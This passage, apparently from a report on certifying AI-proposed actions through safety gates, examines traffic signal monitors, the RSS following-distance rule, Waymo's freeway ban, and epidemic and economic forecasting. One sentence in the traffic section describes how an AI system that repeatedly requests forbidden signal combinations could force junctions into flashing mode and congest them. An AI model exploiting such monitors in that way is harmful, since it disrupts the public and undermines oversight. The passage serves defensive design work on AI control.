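The monitor's protection is narrow, though. Jefferson County notes that a crash or strong wind can turn a signal head so that its green light faces the wrong street, while the voltages still look normal. The monitor also can't detect a queue blocking a fire station. When it switches a junction to flashing, the junction handles far less traffic. In 2014, Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan took control of working traffic signals with the road agency's permission. They found that the monitors would prevent conflicting greens, but an attacker could still cause congestion by forcing junctions to flash. An AI system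 that repeatedly requests forbidden combinations could do the same, so a gate should reject those requests before they reach the lamps and leave the monitor as a backup.

### A provable following distance

A self-driving car's computer can't know what the driver ahead will do, but it can limit the possibilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, used this idea in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The simplest rule is a minimum distance from the car in front:

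d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the car in front. During the response time ρ, the car might still be accelerating at up to a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The formula comes from comparing two stopping distances. During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes steadily at b and covers another (v + aρ)²/2b before stopping, which gives the third term. The front car needs u²/2B to stop. In the worst case the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The rear car therefore avoids a collision if its starting gap is larger than the difference between the two stopping distances.

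Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The response time is 1 second, the possible acceleration 2 metres per second squared, the car's own braking 4 and the front car's braking 8. Then

d = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres

The proof covers a whole journey as well as a single moment, because the car always has a fallback. When the gap falls below d, the car has one response time to react, then must brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap is still just large enough for this response to work when it first falls below d.

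When several cars are nearby, the computer calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest, so it doesn't have to simulate every combination of drivers. Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

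### What the assumptions buy and cost

The guarantee holds whether the driver in front is careful, drunk or asleep, as long as their car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. The required distance depends heavily on the parameter values. Each row below changes one of them in the example above.

| Assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 103 m |
| Response time of 0.2 seconds | 65 m |
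| Own braking of 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| Own braking of 3 m/s², as on a slippery road | 145 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 159 m |

The last row makes no assumption about how hard the front car can brake, so it covers a front car that hits a wall. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow if every driver treated the car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine which behaviour a careful driver may rule out. As with the aircraft collision alarm, the proof does not cover people who act outside those limits.

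If every car kept even the 103-metre gap, a lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour at this speed, roughly half of what a busy motorway lane carries today. Other drivers would also move into the space. If one cuts in 50 metres ahead at the same speed, the rule requires the car behind to brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until it has slowed to about 24 metres per second. Frequent braking like this would annoy passengers and could surprise the drivers behind. A fast, reliable computer and good brakes reduce the problem, but the proof then depends on them.

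The RSS rules aim to ensure that a car never causes a crash and that it makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. They can't prevent every crash, because a car surrounded on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. The safe distances also assume that the car has measured positions and speeds correctly. If its sensors miss a stopped lorry, it can follow every rule and still hit the lorry.

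### Miles driven and a closed lane

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, relies heavily on crash statistics rather than proofs. It compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the records of comparable human drivers. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is Waymo's own analysis, but the difference is large. The record also reflects real sensors, weather and drivers, which a proof about following distance leaves out.

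Mileage is less informative about deaths, which are much rarer. Human drivers in America average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three in that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any change to the planning software should restart the count. This seems too strict, because successive versions share most of their code and behaviour, but miles driven by older versions are weaker evidence about a new version than its own miles.

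They make a similar objection to simulated miles. Even if engineers have shown that a simulator correctly predicts one driving program's crash rate, it may be wrong about a new program's. The new program might occasionally make a strange move that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction because the old program never provoked it.

An average over all roads can also hide a weakness on one kind of road. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt.

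The DMV called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). The DMV's restriction covers driverless testing as well as passenger service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

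Both records can be accurate. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so it had far less experience on freeways than on city streets. A car can also enter many closures without injuring anyone, and crash statistics then don't reflect the danger to the workers inside.

RSS would not have kept the cars out of the closure, because a car can keep a safe distance from every object around it while driving down a closed lane. If the cars did not recognise the closure, that was a state error. If they recognised it and went in anyway, their rules were wrong or incomplete. A gate would need a reliable way to detect closures and a specification that forbids entering them.

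The DMV acted partly because Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May. A correction that works on the closures that prompted it can fail on one where the cones and vehicles are arranged differently. Before lifting the ban, regulators should want tests on layouts that Waymo's engineers have not seen.

### Approving manoeuvres, signal changes and new roads

Individual manoeuvres, such as following another car, changing lanes or pulling out, are the best candidates for model-based approval. A gate can credibly approve them if the sensors have a clear view and regulators have agreed the limits on other drivers' behaviour. Each approval should last a fraction of a second, until the next sensor reading. The gate should assume that any hidden area may be occupied, and treat cones, flares and patrol cars across the road as a closure even if the map shows an open lane. If the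 car can't reliably recognise closures on a road, the gate should refuse the whole road in advance, because stopping on a freeway is a poor fallback.

A gate can certify that a change to traffic signals is safe without predicting its effect on traffic. It can enforce permitted signal combinations, minimum green times, long enough yellow lights and enough time for pedestrians to finish crossing. Within those limits, an AI system could adjust timings every few seconds, provided that the junction returns to a tested plan when detectors near motorway exits and railway crossings show that a queue is too long.

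A simulation can't yet certify that a new plan for a whole district will reduce congestion, or that it won't move a queue somewhere worse. Engineers can use it to rule out bad plans and help them choose which to try. The city can then introduce the plan in a small area, measure traffic on the surrounding roads for several weeks and reverse the change if necessary. The result should count as evidence for similar changes nearby, not for every plan the AI system might devise.

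A gate should not approve a new road on a demand forecast alone, since a mistake takes years to show and is hard to undo. Planners can still use the model to find which choices depend on the forecast. If a two-lane road works with traffic both 38% below and 37% above the forecast, they can be fairly confident about the number of lanes. If the number of lanes needed changes within that range, they could reserve land for another lane and decide once they have traffic counts from the finished road.

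## Epidemics

Epidemics are hard to predict partly because people respond to them, by staying at home, wearing masks or deciding that the danger has passed. Infections also multiply, so a small error in the growth rate becomes a large one within weeks. Forecasts of hospital admissions and deaths a week or two ahead have been good enough to help plan staff and beds, though they get worse when the trend changes direction. Estimates of what a particular restriction achieves are much less reliable, and a gate would need those estimates to approve a policy.

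### What the equations need

The standard model, called SEIR, divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the exposed (E), who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on, the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). People move between the groups at these rates:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. People spend 1/σ days in the exposed group on average and 1/γ days in the infectious group. The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The current reproduction number falls as people become immune or reduce their contacts, and infections start to decline once it is below 1.

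Nobody can observe most of these quantities directly. Health authorities count positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths, and measure traces of viruses in sewage. The counts arrive late, and the share of infections that testing detects changes with the supply of tests and people's willingness to take them. Modellers infer S, E, I and β by adjusting the model until its output matches the counts. They estimate the two durations from studies of individual patients and their contacts.

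Different models can match the same counts. Early in an epidemic, when cases grow at a rate r per day, the equations give

R₀ = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ)

Suppose cases grow by 10% a day. If people are exposed for 3 days and infectious for 5, R₀ is 1.95. If they are exposed for 5 days and infectious for 8, it is 2.7. To stop the growth, authorities have to prevent a share 1 − 1/R₀ of transmission, which is 49% with the shorter durations and 63% with the longer ones. A gate could not determine from case counts alone whether a measure that prevents 55% of transmission would be enough.

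### From 10% to 12% a day

If cases grow at a steady daily rate r, compounded continuously, they multiply by e^(rt) in t days. At 10% a day, they multiply by about 403 in 60 days. At 12%, they multiply by about 1,339, which is 3.3 times as many. This error of two percentage points in the daily growth rate makes a difference of only 15% after one week, but 75% after four.

If a gate's model could be wrong by this much, the gate would need only a modest margin for decisions about the coming week. For decisions about the next two months, it would have to keep the predicted number of patients below about 30% of hospital capacity. Growth eventually slows as people become immune or change their behaviour, but predicting when this will happen is at least as hard as estimating the growth rate.

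Models that project exponential growth can greatly overestimate the size of an epidemic. In September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. That figure assumed 1.5 unreported cases for every reported one. Without this correction, the projection was 550,000 cases, about 19 times the roughly 28,600 reported by the end of the West African epidemic, including those in Guinea.

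Defenders of the projection usually reply that it assumed no further intervention or changes in behaviour, and that it helped to bring about the intervention. Meltzer's group also calculated that the epidemic would be almost over by the same date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited transmission. This is a fair defence of the projection as a warning, but it leaves the projection nearly impossible to check, because the assumption never held. Liberians changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and cases in Liberia were already falling before many of the new treatment units opened.

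A safety specification that counts only the harm an action adds becomes too permissive if the model overestimates the harm that would occur without action. If a gate had used the Ebola projection as its baseline, almost any plan could have appeared to prevent half a million cases.

### How well forecasts of deaths and cases did

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups and combined them into an ensemble. It compared the forecasts with a baseline that repeated the previous week's figure, with a range based on past changes in that figure.

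The Hub scored ranges as well as single numbers. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

A lower score is better. If a team gives 80 to 120 as its 95% interval and the outcome is 130, it scores 40 for the interval's width plus 40 × 10 for missing by 10, a total of 440. A team that gave 60 to 140 would score 80. The weighted interval score combines the scores for several intervals with the error of the central forecast, so a team can't do well by giving very wide intervals or by overstating its certainty.

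COVID-19 deaths were fairly predictable. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Eighteen individual models beat the baseline, but for three of the 28, the 95% intervals contained only about a third of outcomes.

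Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

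Cases were harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the ensemble's intervals missed the outcome in most places even one week ahead, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts.

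*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found a similar difference in autumn 2020. Several models predicted deaths better than a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but they predicted cases better only over shorter periods. The researchers had fixed their evaluation method in advance, so they could not have chosen one afterwards to make the results look better.

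Deaths are easier to forecast because most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, and many have already tested positive. A new restriction would come too late to prevent most of these deaths, so forecasting them accurately is weak evidence that the same model can predict what a restriction would do.

Influenza forecasters have had more practice but still struggle at turning points. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. In the next season, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, but its 50% intervals missed the rise in November and the fall in January. Across all models, the 95% intervals did worst in the week when admissions peaked.

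*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found no type of model that was consistently best over ten seasons, although the ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. The CDC acknowledged in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* that accuracy fell again during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season. Average accuracy over a whole season is therefore a poor guide for certifying AI actions, because the most difficult decisions come in the weeks when forecasts are worst.

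### Scenarios for the months ahead

For longer periods, modellers usually project what would happen under stated assumptions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has done this since December 2020. Each round normally combined two uncertain factors, such as vaccination rates and the arrival of a new variant, according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) found that the hub's scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them. While the assumptions held, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model's, and their intervals contained roughly the right share of outcomes. But nobody knew in advance how long each set of assumptions would hold. A certificate based on a scenario would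 have to expire as soon as a new variant began to spread, which could happen within a week of the certificate being issued.

The Scenario Modeling Hub's method of combining models is also useful for a gate because it preserves minority projections, which are often the ones that matter for a safety decision. It averaged the models' probabilities, so if three models in ten gave a surge a 100% chance and the rest gave it 0%, the combined projection gave it 30%. The Forecast Hub's ensemble instead took the median of the models' figures at each level of probability, which can hide such a minority completely.

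A forecast of a total can be right even when the forecasts of its parts are wrong. The CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that experts expected an influenza peak similar to or lower than the previous season's, but the influenza season was the first of high severity since 2017–18. The combined peak for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a virus that can be dangerous to infants and older people, still matched expectations because the other two diseases were milder.

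In 2025–26, the combined peak was again within 20% of the previous year's, as predicted. But COVID-19 peaked at 2.0 hospital admissions per 100,000 people, less than half the previous year's 4.2, although experts had expected a similar or higher peak. According to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, its scenario model got the timing about right but overestimated the size. This may have been a state error, with the model starting with too little immunity because a large summer wave had just passed. The CDC also lists milder variants and reduced testing as possible causes, and the three explanations are hard to tell apart even afterwards.

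### Forecasting programs written by AI

AI systems have begun to write forecasting programs. Google's system uses a language model to write programs, scores each program on past data and searches for better versions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that, in a test on the 2024–25 season, the system's COVID-19 forecasts beat the CDC's ensemble in most states and had an 11% lower average error.

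Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that this gain came from the data. Hospitals report some admissions late and correct others, so the latest figure often changes. The teams behind the CDC's ensemble had only the figures available each week, while Google's program used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed:

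| Later change in the last available figure | Google's error relative to the CDC ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The two did equally well where the figures hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the reported improvement.

The next test avoided the problem by forecasting in real time. In November 2025, Google Research began submitting weekly short-term influenza forecasts for every US state, and it later added COVID-19 and RSV. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that, throughout the season, an ensemble of the AI-written models matched or beat the CDC's ensembles, which combine forecasts from dozens of expert teams. Bracher and Funk confirm that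 the AI ensemble led the rankings for all three diseases.

Engineers could easily repeat the earlier mistake when testing a gate. If they validate a model on corrected figures, they will underestimate its state error in use. They need to save the data as it stood on each day and test the gate on that.

### Which measure reduced transmission?

To approve an intervention, a gate has to compare what would happen with it and without it, but only one of those outcomes can be observed. In the spring of 2020, most European governments introduced several measures within a few weeks, and transmission fell sharply. Researchers still disagree about which measures were responsible.

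Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London made the best-known estimate in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). They inferred infections from deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May, using estimates of the fatality rate and of the delay between infection and death. Their model let the reproduction number change only when a government introduced one of five types of measure, such as closing schools, banning public events or ordering a lockdown. They also assumed that most measures had similar effects in every country. On these assumptions, lockdowns reduced transmission by 81%, and the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths.

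In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Kristian Soltesz and colleagues reran the original code and concluded that the data could not separate the effects of the individual measures. Sweden never had a lockdown, but transmission fell there too, and the model attributed most of the fall to a ban on public events. In the other countries, the same kind of ban appeared to have very little effect. Soltesz's group accepted that the measures together had reduced the spread. Flaxman's group defended its finding of a large lockdown effect in a published reply.

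The difficulty is easy to reproduce. Suppose a country closes its schools and orders a lockdown three days later, and the reproduction number falls from 3.6 to 0.9. These two explanations both account for the fall:

| | Mostly the lockdown | Equal effects |
|---|---|---|
| School closure reduces transmission by | 10% | 50% |
| Lockdown reduces transmission by | 72% | 50% |
| Reproduction number with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
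| Reproduction number if only the schools reopen | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Reproduction number if only the lockdown ends | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The explanations differ only in what happened during the three days between the measures. If each case infects others after about six days, the first explanation leaves about a third more infections by the end of those three days. Before the schools closed, the epidemic was growing by that much every day and a half. The time from infection to death varies by much more than a day and a half, so both explanations can fit the death counts about equally well. But if the schools reopened, as an AI system might propose, infections would stay steady under the first explanation and rise in a new wave under the second.

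More data helps separate the effects of different measures if governments introduce them in different orders. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner et al., 2021) covered 41 countries and found considerable effects from closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing many businesses, but a comparatively small additional effect from stay-at-home orders. This conflicts less with Flaxman's result than it seems to, because a "lockdown" in that study often included measures that Brauner's group counted separately. The overall fall in transmission is well established, but estimates of each measure's share depend on definitions and assumptions.

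Randomised trials can provide better evidence. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues randomly chose which of 600 villages would get a mask-promotion programme. Compared with the other villages, proper mask use rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. A model could use the 9% estimate with some confidence for a similar programme, but not for a different virus or for a country where most people already wear masks. Nobody has run a comparable trial of a national lockdown.

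### When people react to the forecast

The Imperial model had a structural error, probably a large one, because it did not represent voluntary changes in behaviour separately from the effects of government measures. Any voluntary change therefore counted as an effect of those measures, and the estimate of lives saved assumed that without them nobody would have become more careful as deaths mounted.

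*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used mobile-phone records to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different legal restrictions. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but the restrictions explained only 7 of those points. The study measured visits rather than infections, and people may have reacted to restrictions in the next county. Still, a model that attributed the entire fall to the restrictions would greatly overestimate the effect of lifting them.

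Approving a plan can also change its outcome. Suppose a model predicts that reopening restaurants will raise the reproduction number from 0.9 to 1.2. If people see hospital admissions rising and cut their contacts by a fifth, the number will be about 0.96 and the outbreak will shrink. If news of the certificate convinces them that the danger is over and they increase their contacts by a fifth, it will be about 1.44. Economists have a similar problem when households and firms react to a policy.

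This feedback also makes forecasts hard to score. Suppose a forecast of 10,000 admissions frightens people into staying at home, and only 4,000 occur. Counting the forecast as a failure would penalise a useful warning, but excusing it would let any exaggerated forecast count as a success. The Forecast Hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in behaviour and policy, but only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated included an explicit assumption that behaviour would change.

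Modellers can reduce the problem by recording the contact rates they assume, then rerunning the model with the rates that surveys or phone data later show. If the rerun matches the outcome, the original error was in the assumed behaviour; otherwise, something else in the model is wrong. The rerun doesn't explain why people changed their contacts, and a gate would need that explanation before approving a policy that might change them again.

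Researchers are now trying to predict behaviour with language models. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a system that estimates contacts between age groups for each of the next four weeks, assuming government policy does not change. This could improve forecasts under an existing policy, but a gate that certifies AI actions would also need evidence that the estimates remain accurate when the policy changes.

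### AI systems that propose restrictions

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that closely resembles a gate for epidemic policy. A language model proposes interventions, fixed rules based on public-health protocols exclude some of them, and a learned world model simulates the effects of the rest in each region. In tests based on past COVID-19 and influenza data, the system reduced hospitalisations by about 16% on average across six language models, and by up to 59%.

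Nobody can rerun those epidemics, so these reductions come from simulated futures. The world model learned from historical records, in which governments often imposed restrictions because infections were rising, and imposed several at once. It therefore has the same problem that Soltesz's group found in the Imperial study, unless its structure correctly separates cause from response. It predicted peaks better than other forecasting models in conditions unlike its training data, but that doesn't test its estimates of what restrictions do. Memon and colleagues intend the system to support decisions, with experts approving its recommendations, which seems right.

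*SL-BiLEM* (2026) at least tests the right quantity, the effect of an intervention. Its model includes behaviour, and the paper checks the model's estimates in 27 synthetic experiments with known true effects. The estimates scored at least 0.85 on the paper's measure of accuracy. A model that failed this test would be unfit for certifying AI actions, but passing is not enough, because real people may not follow the rules that generated the synthetic data.

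### Hospital plans, rankings and refusals

A gate is best suited to hospital planning. An AI system could propose how many nurses to call in, which wards to open or which planned operations to postpone over the next week or two. These actions hardly affect how many people become infected, so the gate needs only a forecast of admissions. Managers can also revise the plan every day. According to the CDC's *Behind the Model*, hospitals used forecasts for such decisions during the pandemic.

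The gate should use the upper end of the forecast range. In October 2026, the CDC's ensemble predicted about 3,600 COVID-19 admissions nationally for a week that ended 14 days after the latest data. *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800, so the upper end is about 60% above the central figure. When admissions are rising quickly, even the upper end may be too low, so the gate should use a margin based on forecast errors in past surges. For a single hospital, the gate also needs a record of forecast errors at that hospital, because forecasts tend to be less accurate for smaller populations.

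An epidemic model can sometimes rank options correctly even when it cannot predict their results, because an error in the growth rate can affect every option in the same direction. Kate Bubar and colleagues compared ways of allocating scarce COVID-19 vaccines by age in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (2021). Vaccinating people over 60 first prevented the most deaths in most of their scenarios, although the number of deaths varied greatly. A certification gate could accept such a ranking if it holds under every plausible set of assumptions. The gate should not rely on small differences between hundreds of AI-generated plans, because searching that many favours plans that look good only because of the model's errors.

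Refusing a plan can take much less precision than approving one. Suppose a plan would let measles vaccination fall to 80% of a population with no other immunity. Even with a perfect vaccine, a fifth of people would be susceptible, so each case would infect more than one other person on average if R₀ were above 5. Estimates of R₀ for measles are usually between 12 and 18, so the gate can refuse the plan without knowing which estimate is right or when the first case will arrive.

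A plan to lift restrictions could be approved only if infections stayed within the limit in every plausible model. The evidence from 2020 leaves too wide a range of plausible models for that, and a new variant could make all of them wrong. This is consistent with ARIA's aim in epidemiology, which is to produce auditable models but not to certify autonomous action. An AI system can propose plans and show which assumptions they depend on, but elected governments and health authorities should decide. Where possible, they should introduce measures in different places at different times, in random order, to provide better evidence for the next model.

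They also need a fallback that starts early. If infections grow by 10% a day and patients reach hospital two weeks after infection, admissions will roughly quadruple after new restrictions begin, even if the restrictions stop growth immediately. A region whose hospitals can admit 400 patients a day would have to act before daily admissions reached 100, and earlier still if people took time to comply.

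## National economies

Central banks use models to help set interest rates, and finance ministries use them to plan taxes and spending. People change their behaviour in response to policy, as they do in an epidemic, but economists get far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to have most of its effect, so an economist sees only a few dozen separate results in a career. Forecasts of growth and inflation are useful, but their typical errors are about as large as the limits that a gate would have to enforce. Predictions of a policy's effects are even harder to check.

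### Identities and guesses about behaviour

Some equations in an economic model can't be wrong. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, is by definition

Y = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household spending, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. If a government cuts its purchases by £10 billion, GDP falls by exactly £10 billion as long as the other four quantities stay the same. Whether they stay the same depends on how people react, which the identity can't show.

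For that, modellers use equations fitted to past data. A common one, the Phillips curve, is

π = πᵉ + κ × gap + shocks

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, and κ is how strongly the gap affects prices. Nobody can measure the gap directly, and surveys capture expectations only roughly.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how the bank combines several kinds of model. For the first two quarters of its three-year forecast, the bank relies on statistical models that extrapolate from recent data. For the rest, its main tool is COMPASS, an estimated structural model in which households and firms plan ahead and respond to random shocks. The bank uses a semi-structural model, which follows economic theory more loosely, to trace how interest rates affect different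 sectors. It then uses simple accounting and statistical relations to forecast other quantities, such as unemployment, from the results.

Staff and policymakers also use their judgement to adjust the results, and these adjustments can matter more than the equations. Between 2015 and 2025, three models run without judgement had errors about three times as large as those in the bank's own forecasts of growth up to the current quarter, mainly because of the pandemic. A gate that used only equations people can audit would lose the accuracy that judgement adds.

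Even the present state of the economy is uncertain. Britain's statistical office revises its GDP figures for years, so the Bank of England prefers to score its growth forecasts against the figures published three years later. A gate that certifies AI actions would have to rely on the first estimates.

### How a policy can invalidate its own model

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas published an objection to choosing policies with relations fitted to past data. A forecaster describes the economy as

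next state = F(current state, policy, θ)

and estimates θ, which stands for how people behave. But people behaved as they did partly because of the policies they expected. If λ is the rule by which the government chooses its policies, then θ depends on λ. A new rule produces a new θ, and the old data can't reveal it, because all of it comes from the old rule. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

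Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and half a point lower for each point of inflation above them:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

For years the central bank aims for 2% inflation and everyone expects 2%, but shocks move actual inflation between 0% and 4%. In the data from those years, unemployment (u) and inflation (π), both in percent, fit the line u = 6 − 0.5π perfectly. A gate uses this line to enforce a 4% limit on unemployment. An AI system proposes raising inflation to 4% permanently, and the gate approves the proposal because the line predicts 4% unemployment.

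The policy lowers unemployment only until people expect 4% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5%, and the line has moved to u = 7 − 0.5π. If engineers refit the model, the gate will approve 6% inflation, and later 8%. Each new model fits the latest data, but acting on it makes it wrong. Something similar happened in the 1970s. Earlier data had suggested a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation, but both rose together in many countries, though oil prices also contributed.

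Lucas's remedy was to model things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use them to work out how people would behave under each policy. COMPASS takes this approach. It fails if the things assumed to be fixed also change. For instance, many structural models assume that the same share of firms adjust their prices every quarter, but firms adjust prices more often when inflation is high. The Bank of England thinks that recent years may have brought lasting changes in how firms set prices and wages.

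Christopher Sims, another American economist, replied to Lucas that most policy decisions continue a familiar pattern. People learn little from a quarter-point rise by a central bank that often makes such changes, so the old relations should roughly hold. This reply is good for routine decisions but weaker for an AI system that searches for unusual policies. It is weaker still for the gate, which is itself a new rule and can change the behaviour that the model describes even by refusing an action. If people learned that the gate refuses any interest-rate rise that would take predicted unemployment above 6%, for example, firms and workers could raise prices and wages more confidently whenever unemployment was close to 6%, because they would know that the central bank could not respond.

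### Recessions that forecasters missed

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell. This happened 153 times, or in about 12% of country-years. The table shows how private economists' average forecast performed as each recession approached.

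| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 0.4 points |

By October of the year before, forecasters had lowered their forecasts for 134 of the 153 recessions, but by far too little. Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical to the private ones, so a gate that required both to agree would have added hardly any protection. An economist quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019) said that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a rich country's recession more than a few months ahead.

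An and colleagues found that forecasters underestimated booms as well as recessions, which suggests that their models and data have trouble with any large departure from normal. Forecasters may also hesitate to predict a recession because they fear the embarrassment of a false alarm. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to the results.

These counts are slightly unfair, because a central forecast of positive growth can still allow for a considerable risk of recession. If the forecast is 1% growth and the typical error is 1.8 points, output has a 29% chance of falling. A gate should use that probability instead of the central forecast. Doing so would not have corrected most of the forecasts made in April of the year before, when the average forecast was 3% growth.

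### Typical errors in calm and turbulent years

The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, publishes the typical errors of past forecasts alongside its own projections. Its figures come from forecasts that government and private economists made in the summers of 2006 to 2025. Under certain assumptions, about 70% of outcomes should fall within these distances of the forecast, in percentage points:

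| | Same year | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The first column covers only about six months, because half the year has passed by summer. The Federal Reserve also notes that its policymakers' projections differ from one another by much less than these errors. Agreement among experts is therefore a poor measure of how certain they should be.

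A projection can go out of date quickly. Between March and June 2026, policymakers' median projection for inflation over 2026 rose from 2.7% to 3.6%, according to a table by Yardeni Research. The FRED Blog shows that the projected interest rate for the end of the year rose from 3.4% to 3.8%. An action that a gate approved in March would have needed to be checked again by June.

Forecast errors also vary between periods. The Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts had a typical error of 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. In August 2021, the Bank predicted that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year, but it reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter.

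About half of that miss was input error. When staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, the gap shrank by about 4 points. The original forecast had assumed gas prices that turned out 77% too low by the summer of 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Other global factors, such as supply bottlenecks, explain most of the rest. The error in forecasts for two and three years ahead looks more structural. Those forecasts stayed too low even after the energy shock was known, partly because wages rose faster than expected.

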